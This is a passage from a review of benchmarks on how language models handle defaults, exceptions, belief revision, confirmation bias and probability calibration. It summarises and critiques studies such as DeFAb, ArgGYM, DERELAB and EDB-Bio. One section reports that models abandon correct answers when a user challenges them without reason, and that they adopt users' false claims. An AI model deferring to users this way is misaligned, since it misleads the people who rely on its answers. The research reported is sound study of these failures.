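| Cats are cute. | Does it deductively follow that Chuck is cute? | No | 25.1% |
| All cats are cute. | Does it deductively follow that Chuck is cute? | Yes | 74.8% |

About 75% of the time, the models answered that the conclusion followed deductively, whether or not the premise contained "all". The models that did best on the first question tended to do worst on the second. Kirkpatrick and Sterken conclude that most models either confuse the two kinds of inference or treat generics as universal statements, though they acknowledge that some may have been biased toward answering "yes".

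A model that reads "dogs have tails" as "all dogs have tails" will still answer the ordinary question about David correctly, because the answer is "yes" on both readings. The readings lead to different results when there is an exception. If Rex is a dog without a tail, "dogs have tails" is still true, and we can still infer that David has one. But "all dogs have tails" is now false, so a model that had read the generic that way would lose its reason for thinking that David has a tail. One of the eight patterns tests this by stating that heavy blocks are on the table, that A and B are heavy blocks, and that A is not on the table, then asking whether B is. Models got 59% of these questions right on average, compared with 80.5% for the simplest pattern, though these questions are also longer.

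This mistake may help explain why chain of thought lowered accuracy by 11 points on average among the 18 models that scored above 75% without it. Kirkpatrick and Sterken read three models' wrong answers and found that the written reasoning often treated exceptions as counterexamples or required deductive certainty. A model that misunderstands generics can still be right about David if it answers immediately, but if it first writes that some dogs have no tail, it may then answer "no".

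The change in accuracy also varied widely between models. Yi Chat 34B and two Llama 2 models lost 33 to 42 points each, while the other 15 models lost less than 6 points on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy barely changed, and two versions of GPT-4o improved by 5 and 17 points. None of the 28 was a reasoning model, so the result doesn't show that current models do better when they answer immediately.

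### Repairing a set of rules

DeFAb, a benchmark from June 2026, combines defaults with abduction. The model receives a set of rules from which something is missing, and has to find a hypothesis that restores it. To build the problems, Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *DeFAb*, drew on 18 existing databases of general and expert knowledge. Their program can treat classifications, such as "bears are mammals", as strict rules, and statements about what things do as defaults. It then removes one piece that a conclusion depends on. The paper explains the three levels with an example about bears:

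| Level | What is missing | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The fact that a grizzly is a bear | Identify the missing fact |
| 2 | The default that bears hibernate | Choose the missing rule from about six options |
| 3 | The exception for polar bears | Write an exception that explains why polar bears are active in winter |

At level 2, the rule "mammals hibernate" would cover grizzlies, but it is too broad to be correct. At level 3, a program checks that the new rule explains the observation without changing other predictions. An exception for all bears would explain the polar bears but would also cancel the prediction that grizzlies hibernate, so it would get only half marks. This check guards against some of the contrived explanations that GEAR would accept.

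Cooper and Velasquez tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi-K2.5 and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 374 level 2 problems and 35 level 3 problems. A solver answered every problem correctly, each in under 50 microseconds. This confirms that the problems have definite answers, but comparing the solver with the models is unfair, because the solver works directly on formal rules and uses the same algorithm that generated the answers.

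In the paper's summary, the best model scores 65%, falling to 23.5% in the worst case over four wordings of the same problem. Both figures are for the DeepSeek model, but at different levels. The 65% is for level 3, averaging 37.1% without chain of thought and 92.9% with it. The 23.5% is for level 2, where the model's average over the four wordings was above 70%.

The four wordings range from English prose to pure logical notation. With the two levels combined, the models scored 15% to 22% on the prose and 73% to 94% on the other three. Cooper and Velasquez infer that the models match patterns in formal notation without really reasoning. But they also attribute the drop to answers that their program could not convert back into formal rules, so a model could get no credit for a sensible answer in the wrong form. The scores therefore depend heavily on how a problem is worded and how the model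 phrases its answer. Someone would have to read the answers to learn how much worse the models reason about prose.

At level 3, the program could not read 81% of Kimi-K2.5's answers, but 72.5% of those it could read were correct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often gave a readable rule that did not explain the observation, so its problem was mostly reasoning, at least with these prompts. When the same researchers tested the models on Allaway and McKeown's questions about generics, Kimi-K2.5 scored 0% and the DeepSeek model 1%, because nearly all their answers were empty or unreadable.

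Chain of thought raised GPT-5.2's score from 7.9% to 87.1% at level 3 but lowered it from 78.5% to 47.5% at level 2. Some of the improvement at level 3 may be due to clearer instructions, since the prompt for direct answers reused wording from the easier levels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse with chain of thought at both levels.

The models also relied on familiar words. On level 3 problems prepared in the same way, they averaged 41.6% with ordinary words and 22.2% with invented ones. They may have remembered facts about real animals and materials, or found it harder to keep track of strange names. With only 35 problems of each kind, the size of the difference is uncertain.

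### Keeping track of competing arguments

ArgGYM, released in September 2026, tests whether models can follow several arguments at once. It uses the ASPIC+ framework, which builds arguments from premises, strict rules and defaults, then applies Dung's theory to decide which are acceptable. One argument can attack another's premise, rebut its conclusion or undercut one of its defaults. Preferences between rules or premises help determine which attacks succeed.

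The 1,440 problems are divided into twelve tasks. In six of them, the model analyzes arguments or translates them into formal rules. For example, it may decide which claims stand, or find where the support for a rejected claim fails. In the other six, it changes the rules or preferences to get a particular result, such as rescuing a claim from attack. A program runs the model's changes and checks the outcome, so any change that works without unnecessary edits can count as correct. In the ART writing task, by contrast, the standard was a single reference explanation.

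Deveci and colleagues tested 18 models, none of them Claude models or proprietary OpenAI models. The table shows how many problems some of the tested models solved completely, each at its best reasoning setting. Problems at higher levels tend to involve longer chains of rules and more interacting arguments.

| Model | All problems | Levels 1–5 | Levels 11–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4% | 88.1% | 76.5% |
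| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 62.9% | 76.7% | 49.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 45.0% | 57.5% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 39.3% | 58.8% | 26.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29.0% | 45.2% | 16.0% |

More reasoning usually helped. For example, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 61.5% at its lowest reasoning setting and 82.4% at its highest. This is another reason not to generalize from the chain-of-thought results for older models.

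Models often got most of a problem right. When Qwen3.5 27B had to determine the status of several claims, it earned 88.7 points out of 100 for partial correctness but solved only 35.8% of the problems completely. It was wrong more often on claims that required long derivations and on claims that the arguments left undecided. A check of 11,671 failed answers to the analysis tasks found only six correct answers in the wrong layout, so formatting does not explain the failures.

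Deveci and colleagues also used the program's verdicts to train Qwen3.5-4B by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training favors those that earn a reward. On new problems, its success rate rose from 20.4% to 53.3%. Most of the gain came from the tasks where the model must find a change to the rules that works, on which its success rate rose from 24.4% to 80.0%. On the analysis tasks, where it must work out what a given set of arguments implies, the rate rose only from 16.4% to 26.6%.

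### More than one acceptable set of conclusions

John's case has one acceptable set of conclusions at each stage, but conflicting defaults can produce several, as in the Nixon example. *MultiLogicNMR(er)* (Xiu and Liu, 2025) gives a medical example. A patient with chest pain probably has acid reflux, and one who is also short of breath may be having a heart attack. If each diagnosis is an exception to the rule for the other, the solver will accept one set of conclusions with reflux and another with a heart attack. A skeptical reasoner accepts neither diagnosis because neither is in both sets, while a credulous reasoner may accept either.

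Xiu and Liu generated problems with one to five acceptable sets and used them to test five models, including GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini and Gemma 3 27B. The models had to answer "true", "false" or "unknown" by either the skeptical or the credulous standard. With ordinary prompts, they averaged about 50%, compared with a third for guessing. Three computer science graduate students, following written guidelines, scored 89.3% on the skeptical problems and 95.4% on the credulous ones.

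Questions whose answer was "unknown" were especially hard. Under the skeptical standard, GPT-4o-mini got only 116 out of 500 right, even with worked examples. A model that stops after finding one acceptable set may answer "true" when a second set would show that the conclusion is uncertain. However, theories with up to 16 acceptable sets were not much harder than the original ones, so the number of sets was not the main difficulty.

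### Borrowing a solver's method, or the solver

MultiLogicNMRer raised accuracy by about 15 points on average. It combines language models with symbolic reasoning by having the language model carry out nearly every step of a solver's algorithm, instead of running the solver itself. The algorithm keeps one list of statements that must be true and another of statements that might be true, and applies the rules repeatedly to make the lists converge. When this makes no further progress, it picks an undecided statement and tries it as both true and false.

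This method raised Gemma 3 27B's accuracy on the skeptical problems from 61.0% with the best ordinary prompt to 82.0%, but each problem required 100 to 200 requests to the model. When Xiu and Liu had the model apply all the rules in a single request instead of one at a time, accuracy fell substantially. The models could evidently apply a single rule fairly well but had trouble coordinating many of them.

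The researchers also had models translate the English rules into a formal program and used a real solver to calculate the answer. On the skeptical problems, o3-mini scored 71.3% this way, compared with 51.9% when it answered the questions itself. But DeepSeek-R1-32B scored only 37.8%, less than with any of the ordinary prompts. When the problems were in more varied English, o3-mini's score with the solver fell to 36.0%, not much better than guessing. A solver gives the right answer to whatever program it receives, so a mistranslated exception leads to a wrong answer. Varied English also lowered MultiLogicNMRer's score with Gemma 3 27B, from 82.0% to 55.8%.

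*LOGicalThought* (Nananukul, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied a solver to longer documents, including contracts, tax law, clinical trial reports and the rules of Dungeons & Dragons. The model first picks out the relevant rules and summarizes how they relate. It then translates them into a logic program, which a reasoning engine called ErgoAI runs. Finally, the model reads the summary, the program and any results before giving its own answer. Across six older models, from Mistral 7B to DeepSeek R1, accuracy averaged 4.4 points higher than with the best ordinary prompt. On questions about exceptions, the effect ranged from a gain of 5.5 points to a loss of 0.8, depending on the documents.

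Because the model gives the final answer, it can correct a bad translation or override a good one. The system also discards any part of the program that ErgoAI cannot run. If that part contains an exception, the rest of the program may support a conclusion that the original document rules out. The researchers try to limit such losses by giving the model every part that runs, not just the solver's answers.

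### Is a formal mistake a mistake about plausibility?

A model can disagree with a solver and still judge everyday plausibility well, because the solver's answers depend partly on conventions that ordinary speakers have never adopted. The skeptical and credulous standards can give different answers to the same question, and neither is the correct account of what is plausible. ArgGYM also compares arguments in two ways: the "last-link" principle compares the final defaults in each chain of reasoning, while the "weakest-link" principle also considers earlier steps. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 92.9% of the last-link problems and 71.8% of the weakest-link ones. The principle may not explain the whole gap, because the two groups contain different problems, but difficulty with weakest-link comparisons is hardly evidence of poor common sense.

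People do not always follow the conventions either. Kirkpatrick and Sterken scored models against expert judgments from the literature, but they note that people in experiments by Renée Elio and Francis Jeffry Pelletier often resisted applying a default to an individual already known to violate another one. According to the logic, Fido's missing leg has no bearing on whether he is hairy, but someone might reasonably think that a dog unusual in one way is more likely to be unusual in another.

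Probability theory can justify similar caution about the blocks. Suppose we think it equally likely that 95% or 50% of heavy blocks are on the table. The probability that block B is on the table is then 72.5%. Learning that block A is somewhere else makes the lower figure ten times as probable as the higher one, and the probability for B drops to about 54%. In default logic, the exception has no effect on B, so the official answer is "yes", but a careful reasoner could hesitate.

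Defenders of formal tests can reply that logicians designed these systems to capture inferences people accept. Almost everyone agrees that if Tweety is a bird, Tweety probably flies, but not if Tweety turns out to be a penguin. A model that gets such cases wrong has made a mistake by ordinary standards, whatever convention the test uses. The graduate students' scores also show that people can learn the less familiar conventions, although these students were computer scientists with written guidelines, not typical speakers.

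If formal and everyday reasoning have much in common, models that are good at one should be good at the other. Deveci and colleagues compared 12 model configurations and found that those with higher ArgGYM scores usually did better on δ-NLI. The rank correlation was 0.82, where 1 would mean that the configurations ranked in the same order on both tests. But stronger models tend to do better on most tests, which may explain this correlation. For Allaway and McKeown's questions about generics, the correlation with ArgGYM scores was −0.38.

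The training experiment is more informative because it improved one model's formal skill. Qwen3.5-4B gained 33 points on ArgGYM. On δ-NLI it rose only from 82.4% to 84.4%, partly because more of its answers were readable, and its score on the questions about generics hardly changed. This was one training run with one small model, and disputed labels limit how much any model can improve on δ-NLI. Still, it suggests that a model can become much better at formal arguments without becoming much better at judging everyday plausibility, so low scores on formal arguments would be weak evidence of poor everyday judgment.

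Some uses, though, depend on following the conventions. If a tax law grants a deduction unless the taxpayer lives abroad, a model that allows it for someone living abroad is wrong, even if most claimants are entitled to it.

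## Do models change their conclusions when evidence arrives in steps?

In the example of John's Saturday evening, we conclude that he is at his club, give up that conclusion when we hear about the accident, and return to it when we learn that he escaped unhurt. In most of the tests described so far, the model receives all the information at once and answers once. In a multi-turn test, it receives the information in steps and answers after each one, so it must retract, keep or restore a conclusion at the right moment. Its earlier answers usually remain in its context and may influence the next one.

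*Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) introduced Belief-R, an early test of revision based on a psychological experiment by Ruth Byrne. For example, the first two premises might be that if a woman has an essay to finish she will study late in the library, and that she has an essay to finish. The model should conclude that she will study late in the library. If it then receives the premise "If the library stays open then she will study late in the library", the official answer becomes that she may or may not, because the library might be closed. If the third premise is instead that she will study late in the library if she has some textbooks to read, the original conclusion stands, because textbooks are just another reason to go.

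The main score averages a model's accuracy on items where the conclusion should change and its accuracy on items where it should not. Of about 30 models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet, the best scored about 50%, the same as a model that never changed its conclusion would score. Models that did better on one kind of item usually did worse on the other. Chain of thought barely helped.

The word "necessarily" in the question may explain some of these errors. In strict logic, the first two premises guarantee that she will study late, whatever the third one adds. But the official answers come from annotators who used common sense, so a model that treated the problems as deduction would fail every item that requires a change of conclusion.

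### A conversation in DERELAB

DERELAB, which Sadhu and colleagues released in August 2026, takes its official answers from a program instead. The program generates a graph of facts and rules about things with invented names, reveals the graph one piece at a time, and recalculates the correct answer after each piece. It resolves conflicts using the specificity principle, and if a conflict remains, the answer is "unknown".

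The default problems use chains of rules about what objects are generally like. In the inheritance problems, a property passes down from a category to its members unless some fact blocks it. The test set has 18,390 questions across 900 conversations.

After each update in a default problem, the model answers two questions: whether the information so far supports the hypothesis, and whether the update strengthened it, weakened it or had no effect. Suppose that a Kitylu is made of titanium, that objects made of titanium are generally used outdoors, and that Expert A is more reliable than Expert B. The hypothesis is that the Kitylu is used outdoors. A simple conversation could then go like this:

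| New information | Is the hypothesis supported? | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|
| (Background only) | Yes | |
| Expert B: The Kitylu is not used outdoors. | No | Weakens |
| Expert A: The Kitylu is used outdoors. | Yes | Strengthens |
| Expert B: The Kitylu is not used outdoors. | Yes | No effect |

The first and third updates have the same wording but need different answers, because by the third the more reliable expert has already spoken.

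Sadhu and colleagues tested nine models, one of them both with and without extended thinking. The prompt told the models to output only the answer word. Only two of the ten configurations, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-32B with extended thinking, could reason before answering, so GPT-5.1 answered without reasoning first. Across all the problems, GPT-5.1 averaged 72.5%, and the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 46.2%. The scores hardly varied across 20 newly generated sets of problems.

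### Supporting and defeating updates

The paper's main measure is the bias gap. It covers only updates that arrive when the model's last answer was "yes", and it equals the model's accuracy after supporting updates minus its accuracy after defeating ones. These are some of the results:

| Model | Accuracy after supporting updates (default) | Accuracy after defeating updates (default) | Bias gap (default) | Bias gap (inheritance) |
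|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0% | 3.5% | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6% | 30.7% | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1% | 20.3% | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.7% | 14.9% | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.4% | 90.7% | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-32B, extended thinking | 88.1% | 87.3% | 0.01 | 0.07 |

Extended thinking almost closed Qwen3-32B's gap on the default problems, making the model much more accurate after defeating updates but somewhat less accurate after supporting ones. This is the study's best evidence that the failure is not a fixed limit of the model, but it comes from only one model of modest size.

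Several models labeled defeating updates correctly but then gave verdicts that did not match their labels. GPT-5-mini labeled 95.4% of these updates as weakening the hypothesis, but its verdict was correct after only 20.3% of them. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 85.1% and 14.9%. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that such models can identify an update's effect but fail to apply it to their verdicts.

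They then tested whether the order of the questions mattered by having six of the models label the update before giving the verdict, rather than after it as usual. Gemma 4 31B's accuracy at labeling defeating updates fell from 97.0% to 26.4%, and Qwen3-32B's from 80.3% to 41.4%. The researchers suggest that a model which has just answered "no" can easily add that the update weakened the hypothesis. That could explain Gemma's result, since Gemma usually answered "no". It fits Qwen3-32B less well, because that model had given the right verdict only 30.7% of the time. Both models also became much worse at labeling supporting updates, so the new order seems to have made labeling harder in general.

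The bias gap did not go away when the order was reversed. Qwen3-32B's gap grew from 0.67 to 0.82, and a Gemma 4 model with no gap in the original order now had one of 0.26. The researchers did not run the reversed order on GPT-5-mini, which had the most striking mismatch, or on GPT-5.1.

### Is the gap confirmation bias?

Sadhu and colleagues interpret the gap as confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence for what one already believes and resist evidence against it. But a model that tended to answer "yes" would produce the same gap without this bias, because "yes" is correct after every supporting update in the comparison and incorrect after every defeating update. A model that ignored the updates and repeated its last answer would also produce the gap.

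To distinguish a model that tends to keep its previous answer from one biased toward "yes", we need updates that support the hypothesis after an answer of "no", as when Expert A corrects Expert B. The first model would wrongly stay at "no", while the second would answer correctly. DERELAB's conversations contain such updates, but the analysis excludes them. Updates after an answer of "unknown" would also help, since a model biased toward "yes" should be more accurate when they support the hypothesis than when they weaken it. The paper defines a category for these updates but does not report the models' accuracy on them.

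The answer options are also ambiguous. The prompt for the default problems doesn't explain when to answer "no" rather than "unknown". The generator also chooses at random between two wordings for a negative update, such as "The Kitylu is not used outdoors" and "The Kitylu is an exception to the rule." The first is a rebutting defeater. The second only undercuts the rule, so we no longer know whether the Kitylu is used outdoors. "No" is still correct if it means that the information does not support the hypothesis, but "unknown" is also a sensible answer, and the scoring counts it as an error.

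GPT-5-mini may have made this kind of error often. In the parts of conversations where the correct answer at the end differed from the one at the start, it ended on its own first answer only 2% of the time. That figure would be far higher if it had usually kept answering "yes", so it probably did move away from "yes" in many cases, but to "unknown" instead of "no". Its verdicts would then be much less inconsistent with its labels than they appear. GPT-5.1 ended on its first answer in 43% of such cases, so it looks more like a model that fails to revise.

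The prompt for the inheritance problems does define all three answers, and on those problems GPT-5-mini's gap disappeared and GPT-5.1's shrank to 0.25. Sadhu and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater variety of updates in the default problems. Clearer instructions could also explain it. Neither explanation accounts for every model, though, because five of the ten configurations had a larger gap on the inheritance problems.

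Models can confuse "no" with "unknown" even when the instructions are clear. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tests models on records with missing facts. For example, a record might list the tests a piece of software has passed without mentioning whether anyone approved its release. If the prompt says the list of approvals is complete, the correct answer to whether the release was approved is "false". Otherwise, it is "unknown". When the prompt declared only some kinds of fact complete, including the one in question, DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly answered "false" 62% of the time and Mistral Medium 3.5 did so 57% of the time. Both often answered "unknown" instead. Llama 4 Maverick was right more than 99% of the time, so the instructions were clear enough to follow. In a three-turn version, the facts stay the same but the declaration changes, so the correct answer goes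 from "unknown" to "false" and then either stays "false" or returns to "unknown". Belardinelli and colleagues report that models failed to keep answering "false" when it was still correct.

Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested people on DERELAB's conversations, so we don't know whether people would agree with the program's "no" answers or show a similar gap. The results show that several models, when answering immediately, give the wrong verdict after most defeating updates, but not that the models favor evidence that supports their own conclusions.

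### The pull of an earlier answer

An experiment at Google DeepMind separated a model's tendency to keep its own answer from the weight it gives to opposing information. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, mainly studied Gemma 3 12B, a small model. They asked it which of two latitudes was correct for a city, then told it how a second, fictional model had answered and how accurate that model was. The message with the second model's answer showed Gemma its own first answer in some trials and hid it in others.

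Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of trials where it could see its first answer and 32.5% of trials where it could not. Seeing the answer also made it more confident, although this gave it no new information. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview also changed their answers less often when they could see them.

When its first answer was hidden, however, Gemma gave far too much weight to disagreement. With two options, Gemma should switch under Bayes' rule only if the adviser's accuracy exceeds its own confidence. If Gemma is 75% sure and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, the odds fall from 3 to 1 to about 1.3 to 1, and Gemma should keep its answer. But it usually switched after such advice unless it was more than about 96% sure. Even when the adviser's accuracy was 50%, no better than a coin toss, Gemma usually switched if it was less than about 77% sure. On average, opposing advice changed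 its confidence 2.6 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule, while supporting advice changed it only slightly more than it should have.

This is nearly the reverse of confirmation bias, which would make models give opposing advice too little weight. Kumaran and colleagues describe two tendencies, one to stay consistent with a visible answer and the other to overreact to contradiction. In a chat like DERELAB's, where earlier answers normally remain visible, the first tendency could produce a bias gap even in a model that gives contrary evidence enough weight. It might also help explain why models in AbductionBench's cyberattack cases mostly named the same group on every turn. Hiding the earlier answers in either test would show how much seeing them affects later ones. The models in the DeepMind study are now old, and advice about latitudes is a narrow kind of evidence, so the size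 of the effects may differ for newer models and other kinds of evidence.

*Martingale Score* (2025) proposes a way to measure entrenchment without official answers. A Bayesian cannot predict the direction of their own next revision, because someone who expects to be 80% sure after further thought should be 80% sure already. The score is the slope of a line relating changes in belief to starting belief. If it is positive, beliefs that start high tend to rise more than beliefs that start low. A uniform drift toward "yes" would raise all beliefs equally and leave the slope at zero, so the score can distinguish entrenchment from such a drift, which the bias gap cannot do. However, beliefs near 100% have little room to rise, which could hide some entrenchment.

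### Giving way without a reason

Models can also change their answers when they should not. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that challenges with no content made models abandon correct answers, but that neither these challenges nor repeating the question led models to correct wrong ones. A user who keeps asking "are you sure?" is therefore more likely to make the model give up a correct answer than fix a wrong one.

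Making models harder to sway can also make them ignore good evidence. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, asked four recent models multiple-choice questions and added a claim that contradicted the model's answer. The prompt attributed the claim either to the user or to a more credible source, such as an expert or a lookup tool. Half of the claims were correct. Claude Opus 5 appears much less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 5, since it adopted 21% of the users' claims and Sonnet adopted 78%. But Opus also adopted only 27% of the claims from the more credible sources, against 98% for Sonnet.

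By these figures, Sonnet gave in to users far too readily, but it distinguished between a bare assertion and a reliable source more sharply than Opus, which treated the two almost alike. The percentages combine helpful and harmful claims, so we cannot tell from them which model ended up with the right answer more often.

Shapira and colleagues found the same link within single models. Instructions that warned a model only against deferring to the user also made it less responsive to other sources. The researchers then took two small open models and set to zero 1,000 weights in each that supported deference to users. The models deferred less to users, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. Telling the larger models that only an independent grader would see their answers had little effect on how much users' false claims swayed them, which is evidence against the idea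 that they were just trying to please users.

A test of revision should therefore include both messages that merely disagree and messages that contain relevant evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) follows a model's first answer with one or the other. A model that never changes its answer would do perfectly when the message merely disagrees but fail when it contains evidence.

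Irrelevant facts can also lead models to change their conclusions wrongly. In DERELAB's tree-shaped inheritance problems, some updates concern a branch that has no bearing on the hypothesis. Llama 3.1 8B switched to a wrong answer after 36% of these updates in the easy problems, and Llama 3.1 70B after 15%. GPT-5.1 and Gemma 4 31B did so less than 1% of the time. But when updates were relevant, Gemma's confidence in the correct answer on the hard problems fell by about six percentage points for each additional step between the update and the hypothesis. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) found that neutral and redundant evidence caused little revision on average in models' judgments of patients' risk of needing a ventilator.

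### When the model looks for the evidence itself

In the tests above, the researchers decide what the model reads next. A model that searches for its own evidence can also go wrong by never finding the facts that would change its mind. Psychologists study this form of confirmation bias with a game in which players try to work out a hidden rule about sets of three numbers. A player who suspects "even numbers that go up by two" might keep trying sets like 8, 10, 12. These sets would also fit the rule "numbers that go up", so the player can only tell the two rules apart by trying a set like 1, 2, 3, which fits the second rule but not the first.

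Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, had eleven models play this game and found that they often proposed sets that fit their current guess. Instructions designed to counter this habit in people raised the models' average rate of discovering the rule from 42% to 56%. The models could evidently test their guesses better than they did by default, but even with the instructions they missed the rule almost half the time.

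In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) gave ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a search tool and a small collection of documents about invented people and events. The first page of results always contained one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one that was neutral. Putting the misleading document ahead of the correct one made Opus 5 adopt the wrong answer 26 percentage points more often, and GPT-5.6 Sol 45.5 points more often. When the models received all the evidence in full at the start, Xiao and Yu detected an order effect in only one of the ten. That version was also easier because the models did not have to choose which documents to open.

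When the misleading document came first, Opus 5 mostly erred by not opening the correct document, while GPT-5.6 Sol often failed to use it after reading it. Opus adopted the wrong answer in 43% of the 142 trials where it didn't open the correct document and in none of the 58 where it did. Sol opened it in nearly every trial and still adopted the wrong answer 69% of the time. Each model had only three actions per question, enough for one search and two documents, so allowing more actions might have helped Opus more than Sol. These rates are approximate because they count any incorrect reply that mentions the wrong candidate as adopting the wrong answer.

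In medical diagnosis, *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) found that rearranging the same evidence changed models' final diagnoses even when their beliefs were similar. In emergency triage, *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) found that six models relied heavily on the patient's main complaint and stopped improving as more of the conversation became available.

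Xiao and Yu also ran searches in which the user began by suggesting a wrong answer. This lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 42 points, and the model found evidence against the suggestion much less often. Claude Haiku 4.5 found such evidence as often as before, but its accuracy still fell by 15 points. The suggestion had no detectable effect on the accuracy of Opus 5, the model that had left the correct document unopened in most of the first set of trials.

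Most models were also less likely to change strategy after ten steps of fruitless searching than after an equally long but neutral history. The difference was 15 points for Opus 5 and 63.5 points for Qwen3-Next, an open model. Describing the earlier work as the model's own rather than someone else's made no detectable difference. This suggests that the effect comes from the content of the history rather than from models sticking to their own earlier decisions.

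Telling a model to look for opposing evidence did not reliably solve the problem. In some cases, models opened more of the evidence against the user's suggestion but became less accurate. In others, they became more accurate but opened hardly any more of it.

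## Do models give evidence the right weight?

A model can adjust its confidence in the right direction but by the wrong amount, and researchers can't detect this error from δ-NLI's labels. They can measure it in experiments with coin tosses, where a formula gives the exact answer. Most real evidence has no such formula, but researchers can compare many of a model's stated probabilities with what turned out to be true.

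### How to score a probability

Suppose four glasses fall from a table and two of them break. Before anyone looks, one forecaster gives every glass a 50% chance of having broken. Another gives 20% to each of the two that broke and 5% to each of the two that survived.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The first forecaster is off by 0.5 every time and scores 0.25. The second is off by 0.8 twice and by 0.05 twice, and scores about 0.32, which is worse even though the second forecaster singled out the right glasses.

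The score depends on both calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that things a forecaster calls 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to what is true than to what is false. A common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true hypothesis received a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated, since half the glasses broke, but has an AUROC of 0.5, which means no discrimination. The second has a perfect AUROC of 1 but is badly calibrated.

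The Brier score is also a strictly proper scoring rule, so forecasters can expect their best score only if they state what they believe. Someone who is 70% sure should expect a score of 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%. This property makes the score useful for training models as well as testing them.

### Predicting the results of experiments

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) applied these measures to biology. Their test, EDB-Bio, appeared that October and has 96,000 hypotheses for training and 6,000 for testing. The hypotheses are about whether a drug raises or lowers a gene's activity in certain cancer cells, whether cancer cells need a gene to grow, and whether a genetic variant raises or lowers a human trait.

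One hypothesis is that the drug belumosudil lowers the activity of the gene SGMS2 in a line of bowel cancer cells. The model reads the results of up to 16 other experiments for each hypothesis, and it read seven for this one. Two found that belumosudil raised the gene's activity in other cancer cells, and five found that other drugs had no clear effect on it. A model the researchers had trained gave the hypothesis a probability of 20%. The experiment that tested the hypothesis directly, which the model did not see, did not support it, because the drug raised the gene's activity.

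To track how beliefs change, the researchers took 256 test hypotheses from each field and asked for a probability with no results, then with one result, and so on up to 16. Each request was a fresh prompt containing all the results so far, so the model could not see its earlier answers. Kumaran and colleagues found that seeing an earlier answer biased Gemma toward it, and this setup rules out that effect.

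Igoe and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol in late July 2026, though neither was its maker's strongest model by the end of the year. Both ranked hypotheses much better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.752 and 0.737. But their Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.277 and 0.288, and a forecaster who always said 50% would have scored 0.25. Both models were significantly worse than that forecaster, because the margins of error for their scores lie entirely above 0.25. The researchers describe them only as not significantly better.

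The models mostly gave probabilities that were too low. These estimates may be more reasonable than they look, because the standard prompt does not mention that the researchers chose the hypotheses in EDB-Bio so that half are supported. In the original drug data, only about 9% of measurements show a clear effect in either direction. Cells need the gene in about 10% of gene and cell combinations. A model that assumed such rates and had no other information would answer 10% every time and score 0.41.

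The results for each field fit this explanation. Opus 5 scored 0.338 on the drug hypotheses and 0.292 on the gene hypotheses, but 0.202 on the genetic variants, which come from a catalog made up almost entirely of positive findings. However, telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration only modestly and made their rankings worse. Either the unusual base rate was not the whole problem or the models did not follow the instruction well.

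Much of the error was easy to correct when some outcomes were known. The researchers took a simple formula that stretches and shifts a model's log-odds, fitted it to half the hypotheses in each field, and applied it to the other half. This lowered Opus 5's Brier score to 0.20 and GPT-5.6-Sol's to 0.21, with almost no effect on their rankings. The models' probabilities evidently contained useful information but were on the wrong scale. However, the correction requires known outcomes from the same field, which someone studying a new question may not have.

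### Updates that are too large

A model's final probability depends partly on its initial probability, so Igoe and colleagues also measured how much weight the model gave each result, using the change in its log-odds. On average, every model became more confident in the hypothesis after results that supported it and less confident after results that contradicted it.

To check whether these updates were the right size, the researchers grouped updates that began from similar probabilities and compared how often hypotheses turned out to be supported after large updates and after updates close to zero. Suppose a model quadruples its odds after certain results, an update of 6 decibans, but the odds that those hypotheses are really supported are only twice as high as after a negligible update. The justified update is then 3 decibans, half of what the model added. The slope of the line relating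 justified to actual updates summarizes this comparison across updates of all sizes. A slope of 1 means that the updates are the right size on average, and a slope below 1 means that they are too large.

Every model had a slope below 1. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, had the lowest slope, 0.13, when it answered without reasoning, so its updates were about eight times too large. A version of the same model that the researchers had trained on the task had the highest, 0.89. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol fell in between.

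A model can react too strongly to evidence and still give probabilities that are too low, because its starting point and its update are separate sources of error. For example, if half of all hypotheses are true, a result that is twice as probable if a hypothesis is true as if it is false should raise the probability from 50% to 67%. A model that starts at 10% and quadruples its odds instead of doubling them moves from 1:9 to 4:9, or from 10% to 31%. Its update is twice as large as it should be in decibans, but its final probability is still less than half the correct one.

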